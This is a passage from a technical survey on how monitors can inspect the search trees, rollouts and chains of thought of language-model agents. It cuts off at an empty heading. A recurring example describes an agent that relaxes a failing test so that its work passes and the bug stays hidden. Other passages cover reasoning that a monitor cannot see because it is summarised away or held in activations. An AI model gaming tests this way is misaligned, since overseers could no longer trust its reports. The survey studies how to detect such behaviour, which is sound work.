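In XCIENTIST's "simulation" step, an evaluator reads an idea and rates its novelty, feasibility, risk and several other qualities, and the system combines these ratings into one score. This isn't simulation in the usual sense. The average of such scores summarises opinions about an idea, whereas LATS averages can also reflect what happened when the agent tried something.

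### What a replay needs

As in a tree-of-thought search, an engineer can check the controller's decisions without calling a language model. If the log lists every trial in order, a short program can recompute the counts and averages at any point and confirm each selection. For this, the log has to contain:

- every node's identifier, parent and text, and the iteration that created it
- the path and reward of every trial, in order
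- the selection formula, the value of $c$, and the rules for ties and untried children
- the rule that ended the search and the rule for the final choice
- everything in the model's prompt that did not come from the node's own path
- for real trials, each action and its result, and what the controller restored afterwards.

The final statistics are not enough, because they don't preserve the order of the rewards. Suppose the calendar search runs for 200 more trials and C ends with 80 visits and an average of 0.5. These numbers wouldn't show why the controller tried C at the eleventh trial, or that C was briefly in the lead. The ordered list of rewards takes up very little space, so there is little reason to discard it.

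Small differences between implementations can also make a replay go wrong. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a version of MCTS that stores visit counts and values on the edges of the tree, while Sarch and colleagues store them on the nodes. In the AlphaZero pattern, the program commits to one action, makes the resulting state the new root and searches again. Each action therefore has its own search, and a log of only the last search explains only the last action.

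Regenerating the same tree from scratch is much harder because it requires the same model version, prompts, sampling settings and random seeds, and a provider may not offer all of these. Saving the model's outputs avoids this problem, since the program can reuse them.

### Rollouts outside the tree

A search can easily lose the reasoning in its rollouts. In the search by Sarch and colleagues, each node keeps the text of its own step, the image points visited so far, a visit count and a running average of the reward. To evaluate a new node, the model continues from it until it reaches an answer or a depth limit. The judge scores the answer 0 or 1, and the search uses this reward to update the statistics but doesn't add the rollout to the tree.

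For one group of tasks, which involved finding things on web pages, Sarch and colleagues allowed 20 simulations per question, three new nodes per expansion and two rollouts per node. If every simulation added three nodes, the model would write 120 rollouts for one question, none of which would be in the tree. Their absence hardly matters for Sarch and colleagues, who wanted training examples and could take them from the tree, but it would matter a good deal to someone investigating an agent.

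In the calendar search, for example, the second trial through C returned 1. The agent may have relaxed the test, seen all ten tests pass and stopped. Or it may have relaxed the test, noticed that line 41 lacked the century rule, added the rule and restored the test. Either rollout would earn a reward of 1 and raise C's average to 0.7, although the agent hid the bug in the first and fixed it in the second. A monitor would need the rollout's text or tool calls to tell which one happened.

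Game programs often discard their rollouts, which loses little information when the moves were random. Discarding a language model's rollout would lose the model's reasoning and, in LATS, a record of real actions.

### The cost of a tree

Xiang and colleagues give an idea of how large these records can get. To estimate the value of a partial solution $S_t$, they had a model complete it $K = 128$ times and took the share of correct answers:

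$$v(S_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if completion $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A single tree took up to 20 million tokens, at a cost of about $100, and up to half an hour. (Elsewhere the paper puts the cost at up to hundreds of dollars.) By comparison, the tree-of-thought search on the number puzzle used about 5,500 tokens. The maths problem was much harder, though: Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model in the experiment, solved it in only 8 of 128 direct attempts.

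The dollar figure depends on the model and prices of the time, but any method that completes every partial solution 128 times will produce a lot of text. At 1,000 tokens per completion, each partial solution would need 128,000 tokens, so 20 million tokens would cover about 156 partial solutions.

Storing all this is easy compared with generating it. At roughly four characters per token, 20 million tokens come to about 80 megabytes. But that is about 15 million words, which would take a person about 1,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A monitor therefore needs a program that finds the few rollouts worth reading, such as those that earned a high reward after editing a test.

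A developer can instead train a second model to predict the value of a partial solution directly. Xiang and colleagues recommend this because it is far more efficient. It also works when nobody knows the correct answer, which is needed to score the 128 completions. However, a monitor then sees a single number from a neural network rather than 128 readable attempts. If that number is wrong, the log contains no failed or lucky attempts that might show why.

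### XCIENTIST's compressed tree

Long searches are also hard to publish. Wang and colleagues present one of XCIENTIST's searches as a compressed tree. The root is an idea for how an agent could retrieve its memories, which the evaluator scored 3.74. The tree then shows several attempts to fix the weaknesses the evaluator found. One adds a component that widens the pool of candidate memories, and another splits retrieval into two levels. Although compressed, the tree also includes a failed attempt, which was meant to borrow a mechanism from another field but didn't produce a structured proposal.

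The compressed tree shows only the candidates that Wang and colleagues considered most informative, so a reader can't tell how many ideas the search rejected or whether the omitted ones had similar weaknesses. Readers also can't check the search's selections, because $N$ includes trials through the missing nodes. If a figure of the calendar search left out B, a reader would calculate $N = 7$ instead of 10. The paper identifies the idea with the highest score in the compressed tree, but an omitted idea could have scored higher. Wang and colleagues chose the candidates from a log, so XCIENTIST itself may keep a much fuller record.

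Even the full tree would not show everything that shaped an idea. XCIENTIST stores the evaluator's feedback in a searchable memory and retrieves relevant pieces when it expands other nodes, so a new idea may be shaped more by a failure on a distant branch than by its parent. The replay list above therefore includes everything added to the prompt.

The final proposal was not a node in the tree either. XCIENTIST ran searches with different preferences, such as for bold or practical ideas, and then merged the five resulting candidates. It built the merged idea around one of them and rejected the two-level retrieval component that appears in the published tree, on the grounds that this component made the system harder to coordinate. A later repair raised the score from 3.99 to 4.04. XCIENTIST records in prose its reasons for keeping or rejecting components during the merger, but the visit counts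 and averages can't confirm those reasons.

### What the statistics explain

Search statistics can explain behaviour that looks irrational in prose. In the search by Xiang and colleagues, the controller kept abandoning partial solutions, including some with values as high as 1.0, meaning every completion had succeeded. Someone reading this as a chain of thought would wonder why the model gave up on a solution that was working. Xiang and colleagues think the exploration bonus was responsible, but each tree was so slow and expensive that they did not vary the settings enough to be sure. An engineer with the counts and the value of $c$ could still check each move.

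If the recomputed scores match the log, they fully explain the controller's selection, but not why the rewards had the values they did.

In the calendar search, C's average of 0.7 against A's 0.6 fully explains why a controller that picks by average would relax the test. The statistics don't show whether C scored well because the agent weakened the test that measured its success. More trials would average out luck but wouldn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. If every trial through C relaxes the test and returns 1, C's average will approach 1 and its visits will accumulate until both final-choice rules favour it, which may make the bad choice look better supported.

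The same applies when the reward comes from a model's judgement. If the model also writes a reason for that judgement, the reason raises the same doubts as an evaluator's reason in a tree-of-thought search.

A developer can make rewards easier to explain by basing them on checks that leave records. LogicTrack, the system by Hu and colleagues that tests reasoning steps with a logic solver, keeps an audit log for every step. An engineer who finds a low score can check the log to see whether the solver refuted the step or couldn't parse it. LogicTrack mainly uses a simpler backtracking search. An MCTS controller could keep the same kind of log, but part of the score would still depend on a language model's assessment.

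### Asking questions of a tree

When a tree has thousands of nodes, people need a way to search it for mistakes. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a two-player strategy game. The agent uses minimax rather than MCTS, so it assumes that the opponent will make its best reply. Like RAP, though, it plans with a learned model that predicts what each action will lead to, so a wrong prediction can distort the values that guide its choice.

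Lam and colleagues stored the agent's search trees in a database. A tester writes a rule that the game should never break, and the software turns it into a database query. The software shows how many violations occurred at each decision and highlights them in a display of the tree. A rule can cover a single predicted state, a change from one state to the next, or a symmetry. Under a symmetry rule, for example, the agent's estimated chance of winning should stay about the same if someone swaps the top and bottom halves of the map.

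The developers tried this on one game that the agent had lost. Bases in Tug-of-War can't regain health, but the agent predicted that the enemy's top base would do so in 26,540 of 103,520 transitions, about a quarter. In another 663 cases, it predicted a type of soldier on the field without any building that could produce it, and 611 of these came at its last decision before it lost. The agent won 80 to 90% of its games against other opponents, so errors like these don't always lead to defeat. The study doesn't show which errors changed the agent's choice of move.

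Seven graduate students who knew reinforcement learning but not the game then used the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 of them to be sound and another 12 to be reasonable grounds for suspicion, and about two-thirds of these 110 rules were not variations on the examples the students had seen. This suggests that people can quickly learn to question a search tree. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display helped the students understand the agent's choices better than a plain log would have.

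This approach works for Tug-of-War because every state is a list of numbers, such as a base's health. In a language model's tree, test results and tool calls are just as easy to query, but a sentence such as "I will now cancel the old slot" must first be interpreted, as described earlier. Symmetry rules may carry over more easily. If an evaluator scores a plan much lower when it mentions "the original booking" instead of "the old slot", the wording has affected the reward. A tester can detect this by scoring both versions, without trusting the evaluator's explanation.

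Other questions concern whole branches. Computation tree logic, a form of temporal logic that engineers use to check software, can express them. For the appointment search, a tester could write

$$\mathrm{AG}(\textit{cancel} \rightarrow \textit{confirmed}),$$

which means that on every branch (A) and at every step (G), the agent cancels the old slot only if the clinic has confirmed a new one. Similarly, $\mathrm{EF}\,\textit{no slot}$ means that on some branch (E) the patient eventually (F) has no appointment at all. A program can evaluate both formulas from the tool record.

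A claim about "every branch" of an MCTS tree covers only the branches the search has tried. If the controller gave one option 6 trials and another 1, a rule that holds on both has had far less chance to fail on the second. The tool should therefore report the visit counts with its answer. It can check the rollouts only if someone has saved them.

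## Can a search carried out inside one chain of thought be recovered?

An MCTS controller can list all its branches because it created them. A reasoning model that searches within its own text leaves no such list, so researchers have to rebuild the tree from the prose. They can now do this fairly well for some kinds of problem, but they have much more difficulty establishing that the rebuilt tree shows how the model reached its answer.

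### How models learn to search in text

Most written solutions leave out the search that produced them. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced theory, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Others tried standard tools that didn't work, and published solutions mostly omit those attempts. A model trained on such solutions therefore gets few examples of someone trying an approach and dropping it.

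Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) supplied such examples in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, a version of the make-24 puzzle in which the target also varies. They ran ordinary search programs with 12 strategies on 500,000 problems and wrote out each search as text, including the dead ends. In one sample, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A typical line is `Generated Node #0,4: 18:[24, 44, 38] Operation: 74-36=38`, and a later one is `Moving to Node #0,4`. The label #0,4 marks the fifth option from the starting position, and #0,4,1 marks the second option below that. A simple parser could rebuild the search tree from the labels alone. The sample search generates 30 nodes, although the sixth is already one step from the answer.

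Gandhi and colleagues then trained two small models (250 million parameters each) from scratch, one on these searches and one on correct solutions only. On new sets of numbers, the first solved 51.27% of problems and the second 25.73%, even though only 57% of the searches in the training data had reached their target. The first model's searches contained about two arithmetic errors each on average. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points.

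*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to turn failed searches into better training examples. Software inserts a correct step into a failed search, removes what came after that point, and has the model continue from there. The finished example reads as though the model had found the step itself.

Reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour without a set of example searches. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded those with correct answers. A response with reward $r_i$ then got the score

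$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

and training made responses with positive scores more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0 (leaving aside a separate reward for formatting). The correct ones score about +1.73 and the others −0.58. The score applies to the whole response, so if one of the correct ones went down a dead end and then recovered, training reinforces the detour and the recovery along with the answer.

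During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it reflected on its steps and explored alternatives more often. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain. The company added a reward for the share of words in the target language when training its next model, DeepSeek-R1. This made the chains more readable but slightly lowered performance.

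DeepSeek also tried MCTS. It had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a search could branch between them, and trained a value model to guide the search. It planned to use the answers the search found to improve both models, then repeat the process. The method proved hard to scale. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and when DeepSeek limited how far each node could expand, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model that could judge single steps. It adds that MCTS can still improve a finished model's answers if a trained value model guides it, and that its failure doesn't rule the approach out.

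### Rebuilding a search from prose

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround each other's groups. In a life-and-death problem, or *tsumego*, the solver must find the move that saves or captures a particular group, however the opponent replies. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, uses such problems to study how models search. Each option is a named point on the board, such as T14, so nobody has to work out whether two phrases, like "the old slot" and "the original booking", mean the same option.

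Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from Google, reads each trace and looks for four types of step: exploring a candidate first move, reading a variation (the moves that might follow), evaluating a position, and backtracking. An invented trace might run:

> Black could start at T14. White answers at S13 and Black lives. What about T15? White would take S14. Actually, back to T14. If White plays S15 instead, Black is dead.

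The resulting tree would look like this:

| Node | Parent | Content | Step in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | starting position | – |
| 1 | 0 | Black T14 | exploration |
| 2 | 1 | White S13 | variation |
| 3 | 2 | judgement: win | evaluation |
| 4 | 0 | Black T15 | exploration |
| 5 | 4 | White S14 | variation |
| 6 | 5 | judgement: undetermined | none |
| 7 | 1 | White S15 | variation, after backtracking |
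| 8 | 7 | judgement: lose | evaluation |

The node numbers follow the order of the text, so the tree also records when the model took up each option. Software then ensures that the starting position leads only to moves, that every branch ends in a judgement, and that nothing follows a judgement. A move that the model repeats at the same point stays one node, so "back to T14" doesn't create a new one. The same move in another branch gets its own node. If the model drops a line without judging it, the software adds an "undetermined" judgement, like node 6. A move that the model mentions but doesn't analyse gets no node, and the instructions forbid Gemini to invent moves to complete a line.

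Two experts checked the trees for 300 responses against the original text. They accepted the set of candidate moves in 98% of responses, the order of the candidates in 97%, the links between moves in 95% and the final judgements in 93%. They rated 96% of the trees as good enough for the benchmark's measures, which is odd because the stated criteria include correct judgements, and only 93% had those. Most disagreements came from ambiguous wording, such as "this line" where the text had discussed several lines.

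These figures are high, but the experts were checking trees that Gemini had already drawn. Two people who each drew a tree from scratch would probably agree less often. The rate was lowest for judgements, which a monitor would most want to know because they show whether the model thought an option would work.

### Measuring how well a model searches

Bai and colleagues summarise each tree in a score from 0 to 100:

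$$\text{SearchE} = 100\,\big(0.5(1-\text{SWR}) + 0.3\,\text{SFH} + 0.2(1-\text{SCR})\big).$$

SWR is the share of nodes under wrong first moves. SFH is 1 if the model explores the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. SCR measures how late the correct first move appears. It is the move's position among the candidates, minus one, divided by the number of candidates. If the model never explores the correct move, SCR is 1.

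Suppose T14 is correct in the invented trace. Three of the eight nodes below the starting position are under T15, so SWR is 0.375. The model explored T14 first, so SFH is 1 and SCR is 0. Together, these values give a score of about 81. If T15 were correct instead, SWR would be 0.625, SFH 0 and SCR 0.5, and the same tree would score about 29.

The score therefore requires the answer key, which a monitor watching an agent doesn't have. It also doesn't distinguish searching well from knowing the right move. A model that wrote down only the correct move would score 100. Bai and colleagues point out that Search Efficiency follows accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.91 in their main analysis), but some of this correlation must come from how the score is defined, because a model that looks at the correct move first and longest is also more likely to choose it.

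The models had to find the first move, either by choosing from four options or with no options given. The table shows how the results changed when Bai and colleagues removed the options. Hard problems are at the level of strong amateur players.

| System | Accuracy, easy (%) | Search Efficiency, easy | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 → 27.8 | 39.9 → 26.4 | 34.0 → 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0 → 65.0 | 47.3 → 46.6 | 33.0 → 19.0 |
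| GLM-4.6V | 31.0 → 2.4 | 35.8 → 5.8 | 28.8 → 1.8 |
| Plain MCTS | 33.0 → 5.0 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 22.0 → 1.0 |
| KataGo | 97.0 → 49.0 | 96.9 → 53.3 | 58.0 → 43.0 |

The benchmark's language models range from 2025 releases, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, to early 2026 ones, such as Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so newer models may well do better. The last two rows are search programs that got 200 trials per problem. Plain MCTS has no learned estimate of which moves are promising, while KataGo, a strong Go program, uses a neural network to guide its search.

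Bai and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a good move among four but struggle to find and pursue one on an open board. Kimi-K2.5's fall from 52.0% to 27.8% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option problems right. If Kimi-K2.5 knew the answer to 36% of the easy problems and guessed the rest, it would score 52%. Losing the correct guesses would then account for about 16 of the 24 points it dropped.

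Guessing also affects Search Efficiency. A system that spread its effort evenly over four options, in random order, would score 32.5 on average. With four options, plain MCTS scores between 31 and 36 at every level of difficulty, and most of the language models do not score much higher.

KataGo is much better than the language models on most of these tests, but on easy problems without options, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65% right and KataGo 49%. KataGo is built to win whole games, so it may sometimes choose a move elsewhere on the board. The comparison is also rough because the systems search so differently. On easy problems with four options, the trees from Kimi-K2.5 average about 20 nodes, while those from plain MCTS average about 7,200.

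Those 20 nodes come from about 24,000 tokens of reasoning, more than 1,000 tokens per node. Much of the remaining text may repeat earlier text or describe the board, but it can also contain the model's reasons for preferring one move to another. A monitor would have to go back to the text to find those reasons.

### Trees from other kinds of reasoning

Most chains of thought have no board coordinates to identify the options. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, present a more general method called LCoT2Tree. It uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and has five stages:

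1. The language model condenses the chain into a sketch, a short numbered list of its main steps.
2. The chain is cut into thoughts at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps in the sketch.
4. It labels each thought as continuing the previous one, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
5. A program builds the tree. If a thought starts at a later step than the latest node, it goes below that node. Otherwise the program returns to the most recent node one step earlier and starts a new branch there.

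In the number puzzle, the sketch might have three steps, one for each equation. The failed attempt that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 covers steps 1 and 2. When the model then writes 13 − 9 = 4, it is back at step 1, so the program correctly starts a second branch from the root.

The last rule can also put a thought in the wrong place, because it uses the thought's step and not the option the thought concerns. Suppose step 1 in the Go trace is Black's first move and step 2 is White's reply. If the language model matches "Back to T14. If White plays S15 instead" to step 2 only, the program attaches it to the most recent first move, T15. The tree would then show the refutation of T14 as a refutation of T15.

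Jiang and colleagues tested whether their trees could predict if a response was correct. They collected responses from five reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, half of them correct, and trained a graph neural network to identify the correct ones from their trees. They compared it with a simpler classifier that used only the length of the response. Depending on the model, average accuracy was 67 to 72% from length and 71 to 77% from the tree, where guessing would give 50%. On general knowledge questions, using the tree instead of length raised accuracy for QwQ-32B from 58.0% to 72.6%. On programming, it barely helped for DeepSeek-R1 (81.75% to 81.80%).

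So the shape of the reasoning carries some information that its length doesn't, although part of the gain may come from using a more flexible classifier. The prediction could work even if many branches were misplaced, as long as failed responses tend to produce differently shaped trees, so it is weaker evidence that the trees match the text than the expert check in TsuGO.

Both too much and too little branching were associated with errors. One pattern in failed responses was a node with many explorations or checks beneath it, and another was a nearly straight path to a much later step. However, normal branching varies with the model and the task. Using only the trees, a classifier could distinguish the mathematics responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from those of Grok-3-mini-beta 93% of the time. A monitor that had learned what normal trees look like for one model could easily misjudge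 another model's responses.

Jiang and colleagues state that structure alone can't capture semantic errors, such as a misread problem or an arithmetic mistake. CoT2Graph had the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues also found correct answers with poorly structured reasoning, where the model had guessed or tried every possibility. They expect trees to become less useful for diagnosis as models write more orderly reasoning.

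### What the recovered tree leaves out

When the experts approved a tree, they confirmed that Gemini had read the text correctly. The model may still have settled on T14 before it wrote the comparison with T15. As with any chain of thought, testing this would mean altering the text, for example so that T15 succeeds, and seeing whether the model still chose T14.

The Countdown experiment suggests that writing out a search helps models. A model that can write down a failed attempt can try again, while one that has learned to write only solutions has to be right the first time. But this evidence is about searches in general and doesn't show which branches of a particular search affected the answer.

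A more practical problem is that some closed models, including the Gemini models in TsuGO, return only a summary of their reasoning, so Bai and colleagues analyse that instead. On easy problems without options, the summaries from Gemini 3.1 Pro include about two candidate moves on average, while the full chains from Kimi-K2.5 include more than six. Gemini may have searched more narrowly, or its summaries may have left out moves it rejected.

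Such an omission can make a search look more efficient than it was. If a summary of the invented trace left out T15, its Search Efficiency would rise from 81 to 100 when T14 is correct, even though the model's search was the same. Bai and colleagues warn that token counts and tree sizes from summaries are not comparable with those from full chains, and the same caution should apply to Search Efficiency.

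Part of a search may also never appear in the text. Gandhi and colleagues' training examples include the moves between nodes but deliberately omit the estimates that decided which node came next. When their model writes a line such as `Moving to Node #0,4`, the text doesn't show why it chose that node over #0,1, and whatever made the difference is in its activations. This was a very small model on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a trace can omit how the model chose between branches even when a parser can read the tree perfectly.

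An ordinary model has to commit to one token at a time. Before it writes its first equation for the number puzzle, it may give similar probabilities to starting with 13 and starting with 10, but the text will contain only one of them. Researchers have also explored models that reason in continuous vectors, feeding their internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. In principle, such a vector could carry both 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 forward, much as a controller keeps two nodes per level, and neither branch would appear in the text. That possibility isn't evidence that today's large reasoning models search this way, and a tree built from their text can't show whether they do.

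Bai and colleagues suggest looking for hidden search paths in a model's activations and comparing them with the written ones. This would have the same problem as the probes for locked files. Finding both 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 in the activations would show that the model represented two options, but not that it compared them.

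## Does making the model reason in a fixed format help?

If software can't reliably parse a model's prose, a developer could have the model write in a format that is easier to parse. A monitor would then find `cancel(old_slot)` after a marker that always introduces a planned action, instead of having to infer a cancellation from "The original booking can go now".

The options differ in how much they constrain the model. For the appointment agent, they might look like this:

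| Constraint | What the model writes | What a parser gets |
|---|---|---|
| A tag around the whole trace | prose between a start marker and an end marker | where the reasoning is |
| Markers at chosen events | prose, with a marker whenever the planned action changes | each planned action, in order |
| A template for each step | fields such as "goal", "evidence" and "next action" | the content of each field |
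| A formal language | `confirmed(new_slot) → cancel(old_slot)` | a statement that a program can evaluate |

Simply asking a model to reason in a given format works badly. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction such as a word limit or a required language. The models complied in 57.3% of cases when the instruction applied to the answer, but in only 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning. None wrote its reasoning in JSON, a common data format, when asked to. Extra training raised one model's compliance from 11% to 27%. Newer models may do better, but a model with more control over its reasoning text can also leave more out of it.

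Developers therefore usually train the format in. For a tag around the whole trace, *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{format}} = -\log \pi(t_{\text{start}} \mid x) - \log \pi(t_{\text{end}} \mid x, t_{\text{start}}, z).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the reasoning, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each marker. The term covers only the two markers, so the model can write anything between them. Tags like these let AgentTrace find a model's reasoning, but they don't help interpret it.

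### Markers for a change of answer

Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, train models to write three markers, or cues. An "answer" cue introduces the model's current best answer. A "continue" cue then announces more reasoning, or a "stop" cue ends it. They make the training data as follows:

1. They let the original model reason about a task, cut the trace after each step, and add a sentence saying that it is out of time and has to answer. The reply is its working answer at that point.
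2. They insert these working answers into the trace after "answer" cues, but only where the answer has changed.
3. They train the model to reproduce the edited traces, including those that end in a wrong answer.

If the appointment agent planned to cancel the old slot and then decided to look for a new one before cancelling, a parser would find both plans in the order they were made.

The cues did not lower performance on any of the three tests: the AIME 2025 mathematics problems; Cookingworld, a text game about preparing a meal; and Hazardworld, a grid with dangerous tiles.

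| Model, without → with cues | AIME 2025 (% correct) | Cookingworld (% won) | Hazardworld (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 → 69.2 | 53.3 → 56.7 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 54.4 → 56.7 | 36.6 → 46.7 | 1.3 → 1.3 |

The cues also helped a monitor save computation. The monitor, another copy of Qwen3-8B that answered without reasoning, had to stop the first model when further reasoning would not help. On AIME, it could save up to half of the wasted tokens when given only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them. When given the full prose, it mostly learned to stop the model just before it would have stopped anyway, and it was much worse at ending attempts that never reached the right answer.

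### A rule that parses the latest action

In Hazardworld, the agent has to reach several objects while obeying a constraint such as "Avoid Water". Cui and colleagues compared two ways of predicting unsafe moves. The first used a language model, trained for the purpose but not allowed to reason, to label stretches of the agent's reasoning as leading to a safe or an unsafe action. Its F1 score varied between 12% and 66% during training when the traces had cues, and between 22% and 49% when they didn't. The second was a simple monitor that parsed the latest action after an "answer" cue and checked it against rules built from the outcomes of earlier runs. Its F1 score was 99.54%.

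They then used the rule to override unsafe actions. It stored the last safe action the agent had considered and substituted it if the agent chose an unsafe one. If there was no safe candidate, the agent did nothing that turn. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%, or from about 14 to 29 of the 30 test scenarios. More than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe action contained a safe candidate that the rule could substitute.

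This is a strong result for the rule, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the cues. The rule can classify the agent's final action without them. A simpler guard that blocked unsafe moves and made the agent try again might have done about as well, and Cui and colleagues didn't test one. What the cues add is a safe alternative from reasoning that the agent has already done. The intervention also had a cost: average reward fell from 4.64 to 3.99 before any penalty for breaking the constraint too often. (With the penalty, it rose from 2.45 to 3.99.)

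The comparison also favours the rule, because the language model had to predict an action from prose, while the rule was given the action. In Hazardworld there are only a few possible moves, and the constraint specifies what is dangerous. In the calendar repair, a cue could reveal that the agent planned to edit the test, but applying a rule would still require knowing whether the test was wrong.

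### Templates that label the branches

In Bamberger and colleagues' STATe-of-Thoughts method, a controller chooses a template for each branch of a tree before the model writes anything. For an argument in favour of banning single-use plastics, it might choose the structure "exemplification" and the subtopic "success of existing bans". The software then starts the model's next claim with "For example", and the model continues it. The log records the template's name, so a program can look up what each branch was supposed to do.

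The templates also made the branches more varied. In a creative writing test, each method produced eight texts per prompt. The ranges below cover three levels of sampling randomness.

| Method | Distinct texts out of 8 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-thought | 1.97–2.78 | 1.72–2.40 |
| Tree-of-thought, templates listed in the prompt | 2.38–3.29 | 1.99–2.70 |
| Chain-of-thought, templates listed in the prompt | 2.98–3.76 | 2.59–3.23 |
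| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.24–4.94 | 3.36–3.73 |

Listing the templates in the prompt helped much less than having the controller impose them. A simple statistical model could also use the sequence of templates to predict which arguments a language model judge would prefer. New arguments built from the most promising sequences beat randomly chosen ones in 78.7% of comparisons. Bamberger and colleagues point out that these are associations, so they don't show that a template caused an argument to succeed.

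This method would currently be hard to use on most agents. It doesn't support tool calls, and it requires an interface that lets software write the start of the model's output, which the main closed models don't offer.

### Wrong and missing markers

A label that parses correctly can still be wrong. Bamberger and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 3,000 reasoning steps against their templates. The structure matched in 99.7% of steps but the subtopic in only 87.8%, leaving about 366 steps with a misleading label. The difference makes sense because the software forced the opening words that set the structure but only suggested the subtopic.

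Models also omit parts of a template. *Pramana* (2026) trained models to reason in fixed sections taken from Navya-Nyaya, an Indian school of logic. In one evaluation, 6 of 10 outputs failed to parse. Three of these lacked either the check for fallacies or the final verdict, which are probably the sections most useful to a monitor. The other three had an invalid value in a field, such as a slightly wrong name for a type of doubt.

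A model can stop using even a simple tag. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on examples without reasoning can make it stop producing well-formed reasoning traces while it continues to adapt to its new task. A developer who measured only the answers could miss this. A model can also put text inside the wrong tags. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), about a tenth of outputs broke the required format, some because the model did extra calculations in the space reserved for its answer.

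Constrained decoding prevents malformed output by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested it on five models with at most 4 billion parameters. It raised the share of outputs with a valid structure to 100% for every model, from 78.6% for the worst ones. But the format still allowed outputs that failed the task. When a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model made only the search, and another model made both calls but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the email.

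### What a format does to the reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions significantly reduced models' reasoning ability, and that stricter formats generally reduced it more. Constrained decoding was an obvious possible cause, since it stops the model from writing what it otherwise would.

Later work attributes the harm mostly to asking for a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. For six open-weight models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of these showed it when the model was only asked for the format and no tokens were blocked. Three of the four closed models tested lost almost nothing.

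Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, explain why blocking tokens can be harmless. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and would give the correct answer $Y^*$ with probability $P(Y^*)$. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ of that answer, then with constrained decoding the probability becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*),$$

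as long as the format permits the correct answer. For a one-token answer with a probability of 0.6, blocking invalid tokens with a combined probability of 0.1 would raise it to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

But the proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, and a monitor needs the reasoning itself to be structured. Nguyen and colleagues found that forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6 points.

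The drop in accuracy from a fixed format also seems to depend on how hard the problem is for the model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models for detailed JSON solutions to hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as with free text (88.7% compared with 89.3%), but GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, lost 5.3 points on AIME problems. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, but the two results may be compatible because Fan's format was long and much of Haiku's loss came from responses that ran out of space.

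Both papers recommend letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This does little to help a monitor, because the reasoning that led to the answer is still ordinary prose, and the model wrote the structured version only after it had an answer. Allowing only structured output can be worse. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to respond only with a function call, the model usually wrote no visible reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

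Cues constrain the prose much less, but they can affect it too. Cui and colleagues gave an untrained model 100 traces. Each contained one working answer and the reasoning that had led a cue-trained model to a different one. The untrained model repeated the first answer 73% of the time. This tendency is why prompting and reinforcement learning failed to teach the cues. Even with Cui and colleagues' training method, early versions of the model performed worse than the original.

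### Whether the structured text drives the answer

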